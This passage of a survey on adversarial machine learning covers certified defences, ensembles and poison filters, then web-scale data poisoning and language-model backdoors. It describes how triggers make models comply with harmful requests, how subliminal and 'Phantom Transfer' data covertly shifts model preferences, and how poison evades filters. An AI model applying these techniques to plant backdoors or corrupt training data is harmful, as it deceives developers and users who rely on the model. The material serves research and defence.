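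Only the noise in the direction of δ matters for crossing a flat boundary, so the problem has a single dimension. Let Φ(z) be the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. For a share p of the copies to lie behind the boundary, it must be at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from the original picture. After the attacker moves the picture a distance ‖δ‖ towards it, the share of copies labelled "dog" is:

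Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

This is above a half as long as the expression in brackets is positive. No perturbation smaller than R can therefore change the majority label, where:

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.5, on a scale where brightness runs from 0 to 1, a p of 90% gives a certified radius of 0.64, and a p of 99% gives 1.16. For the same p, more noise gives a larger radius, but it also hides details that the network uses, so p tends to fall.

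The developer has to estimate p by sampling, which is slow. Even if the developer samples 100,000 noisy copies and the network labels them all "dog", the developer can be 99.9% confident only that p is at least 99.993%, which limits the radius to about 3.8σ. Fenaux and colleagues say defences with guarantees are often impractical for this kind of reason.

Cohen and colleagues certified the correct label on 49% of ImageNet pictures at a radius of 0.5. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues raised this to 71% by using an image generator to remove the noise before classification. These guarantees hold for any attack within the radius, whichever surrogate the attacker uses. But the radius measures the overall size of the change, and a change of size 0.5 spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a colour picture alters each value by only a third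 of a brightness step. Changing every value by 16/255 gives a size of about 24, so these certificates do not cover most of the attacks in earlier sections.

Certificates for a limit on each pixel value are harder to get. RobustBench includes one CIFAR-10 model with such certificates, trained with a different method in 2020. Its developers proved it correct on 32.24% of pictures at a budget of 8/255, but its clean accuracy is only 44.73%.

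### Several networks and one vote

Smoothing takes many votes from one network. A developer can also ask several networks and use the majority's label, which works best if they fail on different pictures. Suppose an attacker can steer each of three networks to "cat" on 30% of pictures. If their failures are independent, at least two of them fail together on:

3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 21.6% of pictures

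If all three fail on the same pictures, the vote fails on 30%, no better than one network. If every failure involved exactly two of the three, the vote would do worse than one network, failing on 45% of pictures. Voting can also increase failures when each network fails more than half the time. Three networks that fail independently on 60% of pictures produce a wrong majority on 64.8%.

For cases in between, suppose the three networks succeed or fail together on a share c of pictures and independently on the rest. The correlation between any two networks' failures is then c, and the vote fails on 30% × c + 21.6% × (1 − c) of pictures. With a correlation of 0.5, the vote fails on 25.8% of pictures.

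Researchers rarely report how often the same picture fools several models, but the available measurements suggest that failures often coincide. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a group of twelve networks and found that perturbations computed on one of them fooled the group almost as often as perturbations computed on all twelve. Papernot and colleagues fooled a majority vote among five kinds of classifier. Both tests counted any wrong label and allowed large perturbations. Failures may coincide less often when the attacker wants a particular label, because targeted perturbations transfer less well.

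An ensemble of three networks has another weakness if one of them is public. An attacker can fool the public network almost every time and then needs only one of the other two to give the same wrong label. Nakkiran's standard perturbations transferred the target label to a new network 52.1% of the time. If two private networks each fail at that rate, independent failures help the attacker, because the vote then fails on 77.1% of pictures, compared with 52.1% when the failures coincide.

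Some researchers have tried to train networks to make different mistakes from one another. One method, from *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019), rewards the networks in an ensemble for spreading the probability left over from the correct label across different wrong labels, so that a perturbation is less likely to push them all towards "cat". *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) defeated this method largely by running a standard attack for longer with better settings. The same paper broke twelve other published defences.

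*DVERGE* (2020) targets the features that models in a voting group share. It makes a picture that looks like a dog but produces the internal features of a cat in one member, then trains the other members to label it "dog", so that they learn to ignore the fragile features the first member uses. *DVERGE* reported that attacks transferred much less between members and that the group better resisted attacks computed on outside models. An attacker with access to all the members can still compute one perturbation against the whole group.

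Choosing networks with different designs may not be enough to make them fail independently. On the similarity scale that Cox and Bunzel recommend, most pairs of convolutional networks score between 0.32 and 0.57, so there are few very dissimilar designs to choose from. Even a low score doesn't prove that two networks will fail independently, because Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues showed that networks can represent pictures differently internally and still be vulnerable to the same perturbations.

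Two of the ensembles near the top of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list instead aim to recover clean accuracy, by combining a robust network with a more accurate ordinary one. They reach clean accuracies of about 95.2%, with robust accuracies of 68.06% and 69.71%. A robust network of the same architecture on its own reaches 93.25% clean and 70.69% robust accuracy, so the combinations gain about 2 percentage points of clean accuracy and lose about 1 to 2.6 points of robust accuracy.

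### A vote between parts of the training data

Voting is more reliable against poisoning because the developer can control which data each network is trained on. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training set into separate parts, trains one network on each, and takes a vote among their predictions. A planted example goes into only one part, so it can change at most one vote.

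Suppose 60 networks vote "dog" and 25 vote "cat". Each planted example can at best move one vote from "dog" to "cat", which narrows the gap by two. After 17 such changes the result is 43 to 42, and "dog" still wins. An 18th could reverse it. In general, if the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the number of planted examples that cannot change the answer is:

(n₁ − n₂)/2, rounded down

If the runner-up would win a tie, the developer first subtracts one from the gap.

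This proof holds however the attacker designed the poison, but it requires that the part an example goes into dep

 only on the example itself, for instance on the sum of its pixel values. Otherwise, one planted example could push others into different parts and affect many networks. For the same reason, the developer has to fix the random choices made in training. Altering an existing picture can count as two changes, because the altered version may land in a different part from the original. A lead of 60 to 25 therefore guarantees protection against 17 added pictures but only 8 altered ones.

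The drawback is that each network learns from very little data. With 50 parts, each CIFAR-10 network trains on 1,000 pictures. Levine and Feizi reported that the vote was then about 70% accurate, compared with around 95% for one network trained on all the data. At least half of the test pictures had a guarantee against nine planted examples. With 250 parts, accuracy fell to about 56%, and the typical guarantee shrank to five examples because the networks disagreed more often.

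These guarantees cover far fewer examples than published attacks use, such as those in Schwarzschild and colleagues' benchmark that altered 500 pictures. Guaranteeing protection against 500 added examples would require at least 1,000 networks, each trained on about 50 pictures, even if the vote were unanimous. The method may still stop larger attacks in practice, since the proof assumes that every planted example changes a vote.

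The guarantee can fail if all the networks start from the same pre-trained encoder, because a single poisoned example in the encoder's training data could influence every vote. The method also offers little protection against perturbations added at the time of use, since these often transfer between networks trained on separate data, as Papernot and colleagues found.

### Searching for the poisoned examples

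Filters try to remove the poison before the final training run, so that one network can learn from the rest of the data. Spectral signatures, introduced by Tran, Li and Mądry in 2018, looks for a direction in which the embeddings of one class vary unusually. The defender trains a network on the suspect data, calculates the average embedding μ of all the pictures labelled "cat", and finds the direction v along which they vary the most. Each picture gets a score:

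(v · (φ(x) − μ))²

The defender removes the pictures with the highest scores. This works if the poisoned pictures form a large enough group some distance from the real cats. If they make up a share ρ of the class and lie at a distance d from the rest, they add ρ(1 − ρ)d² to the variance in that direction. If the normal variance is 1 and d is 5, poisoning 10% of the class adds 2.25, which stands out clearly, but poisoning 0.5% adds only about 0.12, which ordinary differences between cats could easily hide.

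Activation clustering divides the embeddings of each class into two groups and treats the smaller one as poisoned. This assumes that the poisoned examples form a separate minority.

Attackers who know about such filters can design poison that breaks their assumptions. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, placed planted examples close together to evade filters that search for isolated points. Adding 3% to a spam filter's training data raised its error rate from 3% to 24% despite the defences. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (2023) added the trigger to some pictures without changing their correct labels. The network had to use other features as well as the trigger, so the poisoned pictures' embeddings mixed with those of clean pictures, which made spectral signatures and activation clustering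 unreliable.

Other filters compare the data with examples that people have checked, but checking is difficult. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of poisoned pictures whose labels were correct. The study also found that a single poisoned picture among 100 supposedly clean ones made one filter worse than random guessing.

SAGE needs only a few verified examples, but some of them must be poisoned. An encoder trained on a separate dataset compares each unverified picture with the verified ones. If s is the cosine similarity between two embeddings, and g is 1 for a verified poisoned picture and 0 for a clean one, the estimated probability that a picture is poisoned is:

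Σⱼ exp(τsⱼ)gⱼ / Σⱼ exp(τsⱼ)

The sums run over the verified pictures, and τ determines how much the most similar ones count. The defender removes any picture that scores at least 0.5. By default, Han and colleagues used 20 clean pictures, two from each CIFAR-10 class, and two poisoned ones. A picture equally similar to all 22 scores 2/22, or about 0.09, so the filter removes only pictures that are much more similar to the poisoned ones than to the clean ones.

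The tests of SAGE covered seven clean-label attacks, including three described earlier: feature collision, Bullseye Polytope and gradient matching. Each of these three used 500 poisoned pictures and was run 20 times at each of three budgets. SAGE reduced the success rate of Bullseye Polytope from at least 95% to zero, and that of gradient matching from 75–100% to at most 5%. On average, it found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned pictures while removing less than 2% of the training set. A rival filter, EPIC, did nearly as well against gradient matching but removed about 40% of the data.

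The other four attacks were backdoors, and SAGE was less effective against them. The table shows how often the trigger still worked after filtering.

| Backdoor attack | No filter | Activation clustering | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91.2% | 4.3% | 13.1% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 89.7% | 89.2% | 27.2% |
| Wicked-Blended | 93.8% | 93.8% | 46.2% |
| Wicked-SIG | 93.7% | 93.8% | 34.0% |

Activation clustering worked better than SAGE against Narcissus but had almost no effect on the other three attacks, so a filter's success can depend heavily on the attack. Another filter, FLARE, reduced the success rates of all four attacks to about 10% or less, but networks trained on its filtered data were only 46% to 55% accurate.

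The defence also takes more work than the figure of 22 verified examples suggests, because somebody first has to find two poisoned pictures. In the main tests, 1% of the training set was poisoned, so an inspector who recognised every poisoned picture would need to check about 200 pictures at random to find two. An inspector who missed 86% of the poisoned pictures would need to check more than 1,400. At the 0.1% poisoning rate that Geiping and colleagues used on ImageNet, both numbers would be ten times as large. A developer who already suspected a particular class or source could search more efficiently.

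Han and colleagues did not test SAGE against attackers who know about it. They argue that an attacker without the encoder's weights cannot calculate the similarities directly. But they trained their encoder on CIFAR-100, which is public, so an attacker could train a similar one and rely on transfer. They also point out that, whatever encoder is used, an attacker could make the poisoned pictures less like one another, so that two confirmed examples would reveal little about the rest, although each picture might then contribute less to the attack.

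## From 2021: poisoned data that many models train on

The defences in the previous section suit a developer who has a fixed training set and can examine it. Developers of large models collect billions of pictures and documents from the web, far too many for people to check, and often use the same public collections as their competitors. A single planted source can therefore end up in the training data of many models.

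Every developer who downloads a poisoned collection gets the planted example, and each model learns from it separately, whatever its design. The attack therefore doesn't have to transfer between models the way a perturbation does. The attacker must get the example into the collection and make it influence a model that also trains on millions of other examples.

### Image-text models

Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, studied models like CLIP, which learn from pictures with captions. Training raises cos(φ(x), ψ(w)), the similarity between the embeddings of picture x and text w, when w is the picture's caption, and lowers it when w belongs to another picture. To classify a new picture, the user writes a short description of each class, such as "a photo of a cat", and the model's answer is the class with the highest value of:

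cos(φ(x), ψ(description of the class))

An attacker who wants one photograph of a dog classified as a cat plants copies of it in the training data with captions about cats. Developers of these models don't check captions by hand, so the attacker doesn't need to disguise the examples, as in clean-label poisoning, or use a surrogate model. Training can bring the photograph and its captions together by moving either embedding, but the attack works only if the photograph's embedding moves. Using several different captions helps because moving the photograph's embedding is then easier than moving the embeddings of all the captions.

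Carlini and Terzis trained models on a collection of 3 million captioned pictures from the web. For each attack, they chose a photograph and one of ImageNet's thousand labels at random. Three planted pictures were enough to make the model give the photograph the chosen label 40% of the time, far above chance. With 15 planted pictures in another collection of 15 million, the attack succeeded 20% of the time. The models' ordinary accuracy did not fall measurably.

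The researchers poisoned one picture in a million in both tests. If success depended on the percentage poisoned, the two success rates should have been about equal, and if it depended on the number, 15 poisoned pictures should have worked better than three. The results fit neither rule, but the two collections differ in more than size, and each rate comes from only 32 models.

Even a 40% success rate is serious when many developers train on the same collection. If ten models each had an independent 40% chance of learning the error, four would learn it on average, and the chance that none would is only 0.6%. Real outcomes are probably less independent, since the models share all their data.

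A backdoor took more poison. With 300 planted pictures (0.01% of the smaller collection), a small pattern in the corner produced the attacker's label half the time on pictures the model had never seen. The backdoor changed the encoder itself. The embeddings of two ordinary pictures typically had a cosine similarity of about 0.1, compared with 0.78 for two pictures with the pattern. Products that contain the encoder will therefore compute similar embeddings for all pictures with the pattern. The backdoor failed on some classifiers that Carlini and Terzis trained on top of a backdoored encoder, even though it worked on the encoder when they used text descriptions as labels.

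According to the review *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026), later researchers designed more effective triggers and extended these attacks to other kinds of data.

### How much web data an outsider could alter

Carlini and Terzis assumed that the attacker could get pictures into the collection. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined whether this was realistic. Many large picture datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the pictures separately, sometimes years after the maintainer made the list. Some of the domain names expire in the meantime, and anyone who registers one controls the pictures that later downloads receive from it, though not the captions.

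The researchers estimated that $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of each of the ten datasets they first studied. The table shows what $1,000 would have bought in four of them. The picture counts are calculated from the published shares, which are lower limits.

| Dataset | Released | Total pictures | Share for $1,000 | Pictures for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
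| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.1 million | 0.61% | 610 | at least 7 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 0.08% | 2,600 | at least 29 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.05% | 204,000 | at least 10 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 0.10% | 747,000 | at least 5 |

Older datasets tend to contain more expired addresses, so an outsider can control a larger share of their pictures. But newer datasets are so much bigger that a smaller share can contain hundreds of times as many pictures. Even a new dataset is vulnerable, because addresses can expire during the months it takes to collect it. Carlini and colleagues checked COYO-700M on the day of its release and found that an outsider could already control 0.1% of it for less than $1,000.

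They also registered a few expired domain names from each dataset and recorded the requests for pictures, but sent none back. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned, and every developer would have received the same planted pictures.

To test whether such pictures would affect a model, the researchers replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained one model on it. The new pictures made up 0.00025% of the data and kept the captions of the pictures they replaced. The attack made the model mislabel a chosen photograph 60% of the time. A second version made a filter for sexual content reject a harmless picture more than 90% of the time. This is good evidence that an attacker who can't write captions can still succeed, though it comes from a single trained model.

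Text collections have a similar weakness. Developers usually train on periodic copies of Wikipedia, and a false edit present when Wikipedia makes the copy stays in it even if an editor corrects the live page minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated from past edits that an attacker could have altered 6.5% of English articles in one copy. Of the 35 other language editions they examined, 22 were more vulnerable. They made no edits themselves, and they expect blocked accounts and limits on editing to keep a real attacker well below these figures.

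Wikipedia is also a small part of most training sets. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) puts it at 0.067% of the documents in one modern collection, so 6.5% of Wikipedia would be about 0.004% of such a collection, or about 44,000 documents in a collection of a billion. That is a small amount of poison if its effect depends on the percentage of poisoned documents, but a large amount if it depends on their number.

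### Checking that the data hasn't changed

Carlini and colleagues proposed that maintainers publish a cryptographic hash of each picture, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A developer can compute the hash of each downloaded picture and discard any picture whose hash doesn't match the published one. After the researchers contacted the maintainers, six datasets published hashes, and the most popular download program added an option to check them. But three large datasets released in 2023, after the first version of the paper, had no hashes.

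The check can discard much of a dataset. Of the 3.3 million original pictures in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million of these matched their original hashes. A strict check would have discarded the other 1.8 million, most of them probably harmless pictures that a website had resized or saved in a new format. Perceptual hashes, which ignore small changes, would keep more pictures, but an attacker can design a picture to fool them. Neither kind of hash helps if the picture was already poisoned when the maintainer listed it.

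For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested holding each copy back for a day and applying corrections from trusted editors. They estimated that editors would reverse 90% of malicious edits within that day, compared with 50% within five minutes.

They also searched two of the picture datasets for signs that somebody had already carried out such an attack. They found no malicious changes.

### A chosen classification through instruction tuning

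Attackers can also poison language models during fine-tuning. After a model has learned from web text, its developer usually fine-tunes it on thousands of tasks written as instructions, some of them contributed by volunteers or users. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) describes how Wan, Wallace and colleagues planted examples in this data to make models misclassify any text that contained a certain phrase.

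The researchers used "James Bond" as the phrase and fine-tuned models with 770 million to 11 billion parameters. They put the poison into five of ten training datasets, which taught the models to judge whether a text was favourable or whether it was abusive. They tested the models on 13 similar datasets not used in training. All the test texts were negative, and the attack succeeded if the model called them positive.

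With 100 falsely labelled examples planted, the models misclassified 92.8% of the test texts. With 100 correctly labelled examples, the rate was 55.6%, and it rose to 71.6% with 200 and 77.6% with 400. The attack worked less well on the smallest model, which misclassified 24.8% of the texts when the labels were correct. The researchers could also make the phrase "this talentless actor" count as praise.

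They chose the examples by using another language model as a surrogate to find texts that used the phrase often and that a model would probably consider negative. Random examples with false labels also worked. They did better than the chosen examples on reviews (83.8% compared with 69.2%) but had much less effect on the datasets about abuse.

These results show that poison in a few tasks can affect a model's answers on others. They are weaker evidence about what happens when poison is mixed into much more clean data. The ten datasets had roughly 500 examples each, so 100 planted examples were about 2% of the total, a far larger share than an outsider could expect to control in a large web collection.

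The researchers also tried two defences. Stopping training after two passes through the data instead of ten lowered the attack's success rate from 92.8% to 21.4% and the model's ordinary accuracy by 4.5%. Filtering out the 6.3% of examples with the highest loss removed half of the poison, which lowered the success rate to 35.2% and accuracy by 3%. The filter worked less well later in training. After six passes, the model had already learned the poison, and removing half of it by the same method would have meant discarding 53.2% of the training data.

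### 250 documents at every size

If poisoning a model requires controlling a fixed percentage of its training data, attackers must plant more documents to poison larger models, which train on more data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. Their experiments were the largest up to that time on poisoning during pretraining, the first and longest stage of a language model's training. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words and parts of words).

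Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens. The attack aimed to make the finished model write gibberish after the trigger but normal text otherwise. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which is exp(L) for an average loss of L per token. A perplexity of 50 means the text is about as hard to predict as a random choice among 50 tokens. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50.

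With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 for every model size. No attack with 100 documents succeeded. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, and the table shows how small a share of the training data that was.

| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Poisoned share |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 6 billion | 0.0070% |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
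| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.00030% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The poisoned share falls about 43-fold from the first row to the last, but the attack's success changes little. (Souly and colleagues give the smallest model's share as 0.0035%, which makes the fall about 22-fold, but they also trained that model on half as much data.) In most of these comparisons the model grew along with the data, and larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the dilution. But the researchers also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on double the usual amount of data, and the number of poisoned documents still mattered much more than their share.

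They found the same pattern with a trigger that made a model switch from English to German. They took a partly trained public model with 6.9 billion parameters and continued its training with between 0.1% and 5% of the examples poisoned. The attack had similar success rates on models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples, whatever the percentage. But when many poisoned examples shared a batch (the group of examples that a model processes before each update of its weights), the attack required more of them, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour.

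The researchers then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a public model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests, and planted examples in which it complied when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely affected the attack's success, which again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. They got similar results with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's commercial service.

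Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning gets easier as models grow, because larger training sets give attackers more places to plant documents while the number of documents they need stays about the same. This assumes the trend continues beyond 13 billion parameters, and commercial models also get much more training after the stage the researchers poisoned. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) cites their paper as evidence that such backdoors survive this later training, but Souly and colleagues say they did not test that. When they continued pretraining on clean text, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened.

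Making a model produce gibberish or German is also different from forcing a chosen classification. Gibberish is an obvious failure, whereas the attacks by Wan and colleagues produced plausible wrong labels. Nobody has shown that 250 poisoned documents in the pretraining data are enough to cause that kind of error at all these model sizes.

### When clean data strengthens the poison

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases in which adding clean data made the poisoning attack much stronger. If only the number of poisoned examples mattered, the added data should have made no difference.

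In one experiment, the researchers trained a small classifier of handwritten digits. They added a white patch to 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them "7". The training data also included correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When the researchers put the patch on new pictures of these four digits, the classifier called them sevens only 9.8% of the time. The rate rose to 60.5% when they added 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4, without the patch, to the training data. The classifier almost never made this mistake on pictures without the patch.

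Before the researchers added the clean pictures, every 0 to 4 in the training data had both a patch and the label "7". The classifier could fit the data by learning to label those digit shapes "7", so training did little to make it rely on the patch. With the clean pictures added, the classifier could no longer fit the data by shape alone.

Clarke and colleagues describe this with a regression model, in which a weighted sum of two features predicts the attacker's result, y:

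y = w₁ · task + w₂ · trigger

Suppose that in every poisoned example the task feature is 3, the trigger feature is 1, and y should be 1. Any weights with 3w₁ + w₂ = 1 fit perfectly. Regularisation favours small weights, which gives w₁ = 0.3 and w₂ = 0.1, so the trigger accounts for only a tenth of the result. Adding clean examples in which the task feature is still 3 but the trigger feature and y are both 0 pushes w₁ to 0 and w₂ to 1, so the trigger alone produces the attacker's result.

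They saw a similar effect in Qwen3-8B, a public language model from Alibaba. A copy of the model, instructed to answer in German, wrote the poisoned examples, which were 5,000 lists of numbers. Each list came with a request from a user called Michael. A model fine-tuned only on these lists never answered ordinary questions in German. After the researchers added 100,000 clean lists for other users to the training data, the model answered in German 72% of the time when the question mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned other names.

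With the total held at 30,000 lists, the success rate was zero with no poison, 58.7% with 30% poison and zero when every list was poisoned. A developer who tested a suspicious dataset on its own could therefore conclude that it was harmless, even though mixing it with clean data could create a backdoor. The clean examples had to resemble the poisoned ones, because unrelated instructions weakened the effect.

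These results don't necessarily contradict those of Souly and colleagues. The models in that study always saw plenty of clean examples to contrast with the poison, and in the fine-tuning test on harmful requests, the researchers paired every poisoned request with a harmful request that the model should refuse. More clean data might therefore have made little difference.

### Preferences that pass from one model to another

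The lists of numbers in that experiment contained no German words. Cloud and colleagues discovered this kind of effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes their method. Researchers instruct a teacher model to display a trait, such as an obsession with cats, while it continues sequences of numbers. A student model then trains on those numbers and sometimes names cats as its favourite animal.

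Many developers train on text that other models wrote, so the effect could spread a trait widely. But it largely failed when the teacher and student came from different model families. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, note that it almost disappeared when Cloud and colleagues trained a Qwen model on data from GPT-4o. This suggests that the hidden signal depended on the initial weights that the teacher and student shared. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues similarly found that attacks on internal representations rarely worked on separately trained networks.

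Draganov and colleagues then produced poisoned data that did cross between model families. Their examples look like ordinary instructions with short answers and don't openly mention the subject that the attacker wants the student to favour. The teachers were Google's Gemma-3-12B and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The students were those two models plus GPT-4.1 Mini and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo-2-13B. The four target subjects were Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin and the United Kingdom.

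They measured success by asking each student 50 differently worded questions about its favourite religion, leader or country and counting how often it named the target. The attack worked for nearly every combination of teacher, student and target. The main exception was the data that GPT-4.1 wrote to promote Stalin, which had little effect. Students trained on clean data almost never named the target.

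The researchers later added three students from other families or generations, all trained on data from Gemma-3-12B. In each case, a student trained on clean data never named the target.

| Student | Names Reagan | Names Catholicism |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 6% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 40% |
| Qwen3-14B | 96% | 12% |

A student's resemblance to the teacher did not predict how well the attack worked. Gemma-4 is the teacher's closest relative, but it had the lowest rate for Reagan, with three answers out of 50. Qwen3 was the most vulnerable student for one target and the least vulnerable for the other. An attacker could therefore expect some effect on many models but could not rely on affecting any particular one.

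The researchers suggest that different models learn similar associations from web text, so they all link the same subtle habits of wording to the same subject. These associations would resemble the shared features that help perturbations transfer. The researchers have not identified which habits are responsible. When they created the preference by altering a teacher's internal activations instead of giving it an instruction, the resulting data worked much less well, even though it openly expressed the preference.

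### Why the defences failed

Draganov and colleagues tested ten defences that treat the data before training, plus a control that removed 10% of the examples at random. None of them stopped the attack consistently. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named the target after the control and after five of the defences.

| Treatment | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove 10% at random | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
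| Language model that knows the attack removes suspicious examples | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Language model rewrites every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |
| Activation clustering | 56% | 64% | 49% | 30% |
| Spectral signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
| Classifier trained on examples of the poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |

Rewriting cut the success rate by more than half for three of the four targets, though the researchers call its effect "marginal". The reductions were mostly smaller on the larger GPT-4.1. The classifier completely stopped the attack for Stalin, but its training data included poison for all four targets, which gave it an unrealistic advantage.

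The other filters failed partly because of how the test was designed. Every example in the main datasets came from the poisoned teacher, so activation clustering and spectral signatures lacked the clean majority they need for comparison. Even a filter that removed half of the poison would have left a dataset made up entirely of poison. The results show that such data is hard to recognise or clean, but they are weaker evidence about an attacker who controls only a small part of a developer's data.

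The researchers also made a backdoor version, in which mentioning Reagan made the student favour Catholicism. Half of its 50,000 examples were clean, and the backdoor survived both the language-model filter and the rewriting. Asking the finished models direct questions exposed the simple version every time, but also raised false alarms in 30% of tests on a clean model. This questioning worked much less well on the backdoored models.

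The attack changed a preference, and the researchers did not test whether it could make a classifier give a chosen label. A model that names Reagan as its favourite leader might also be more lenient when it judges articles about him, but testing this would need a separate experiment.

### Number or percentage

Souly and colleagues found that an attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, but in *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov and colleagues found that it depended on their percentage. They fine-tuned Gemma-3 on 5,000 or 10,000 examples that promoted Catholicism to varying degrees. A mixture of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean, which had twice as many poisoned examples but the same percentage (40%).

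The most likely reason is the trigger. The formula from *DSA* for backdoored image classifiers shows why it might matter. With ρ as the poisoned share of the data, and p and q as how common an input is among clean and poisoned examples, the probability of the attacker's answer is:

ρq / ((1 − ρ)p + ρq)

A rare trigger never appears in clean data, so p is 0. The formula then gives 1, however small ρ is, because no clean example contradicts the poison. The main attack in *Phantom Transfer* has no trigger. Its poisoned and clean examples contain the same kinds of questions, so p and q are about equal, and the formula gives about ρ, the fraction of the data that is poisoned.

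The formula is only a rough guide to either experiment. It leaves out the minimum amount of poison that a model needs, and it doesn't account for the failure of 100 documents in pretraining. A preference that shows up on unrelated questions is also more complicated than a label for one input. Still, the formula suggests that an attack with a fairly common trigger would fall between the two cases. Suppose an attacker plants 250 documents with a phrase that also appears in one of every million ordinary documents. About 96% of the documents containing the phrase would be poisoned in a collection of 10 million, but only 20% in a collection of a billion.

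The experiments differ in other ways too:

- Souly and colleagues varied the amount of pretraining data 43-fold and the clean fine-tuning data 100-fold. Draganov and colleagues compared datasets that differed only twofold in size, with one student and one target.
- The poisoned documents in the pretraining experiments displayed the unwanted behaviour openly. In *Phantom Transfer* each example carried only a faint signal, which clean examples might easily drown out.
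- Souly and colleagues often increased the size of the model along with the data, while Draganov and colleagues kept the model the same. This can't be the whole explanation, because the number of poisoned examples also mattered most when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a single model.

The choice of poisoned examples can matter as much as their number or percentage. In *Phantom Transfer*, 5,000 poisoned answers to open-ended requests made the student name Catholicism more than half the time, but 5,000 answers to more restrictive requests did so less than 20% of the time. Wan and colleagues found a similar effect when they tried to make a model fail at every kind of task. They always planted 756 examples but varied the number of tasks they spread them over. With two poisoned tasks, the trigger lowered the model's scores by 10.6 points, barely more than the 8.1 points for an unpoisoned model.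 With 36 tasks, the drop was 43 to 46 points.

A direct test would use one behaviour, with and without a rare trigger, and vary the amounts of clean and poisoned data separately. The backdoor version of *Phantom Transfer* would suit this test, but the paper's main results cover only an equal mixture of clean and poisoned examples. Until someone runs such a test, developers shouldn't count on clean data to weaken a backdoor with a rare trigger, though it may well weaken an attack that shifts a model's general preferences.

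### Poisoning campaigns

In 2026 some opponents of AI development began trying to poison training data. The best-known campaign, Poison Fountain, aims to get corrupted material into the data that AI companies collect from the web. The study by Souly and colleagues gives its supporters only limited evidence. The small number of documents in that study all taught the model one response to one trigger, which is a different goal from making a model worse in general.

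Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied this kind of damage. They trained language models with a share ε of their data corrupted and measured how much the perplexity of clean text rose compared with an unpoisoned model. The relative increase, Δ, approximately followed:

Δ = C · εᵃ

C and a are constants for a given model and stage of training. If the model changes smoothly as the poison increases, a standard mathematical argument gives a = 2, so a tenth of the poison would do a hundredth of the damage. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, which the researchers attribute to rare, extreme examples in the data.

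In this formula, the damage depends on the percentage of poison. If a campaign produces a fixed amount of material while training sets keep growing, its effect on any one model should shrink, unless larger models are sensitive enough to offset the lower percentage. Halder and colleagues found that sensitivity varied with model size and training time. But they used much higher percentages of poison than backdoor studies do, so their results may not extend to the tiny percentages a campaign could achieve.

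*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* looks at content that outsiders add to other people's web pages. Such content could spread much more widely than edits to Wikipedia, but to affect a model it must be on the page when a crawler visits and then survive the developer's filters. Developers also remove duplicates, which could eliminate material that a campaign copies to many sites.

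None of these studies examined a model trained on Poison Fountain's material, so they provide no evidence that the campaign has changed how any model behaves.

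## From 2023: planted documents in retrieval systems

A document planted in a retrieval system's store can change the answers of existing models, whereas poisoned training data affects only models later trained on it.

### The two conditions

In a system like the animal shelter's assistant, the retriever embeds the question q as E(q) and each document p as E′(p), sometimes using a second encoder for the documents. It scores each document by the similarity of the two embeddings, often their dot product E(q) · E′(p), and passes the k highest-scoring documents to the answering model.

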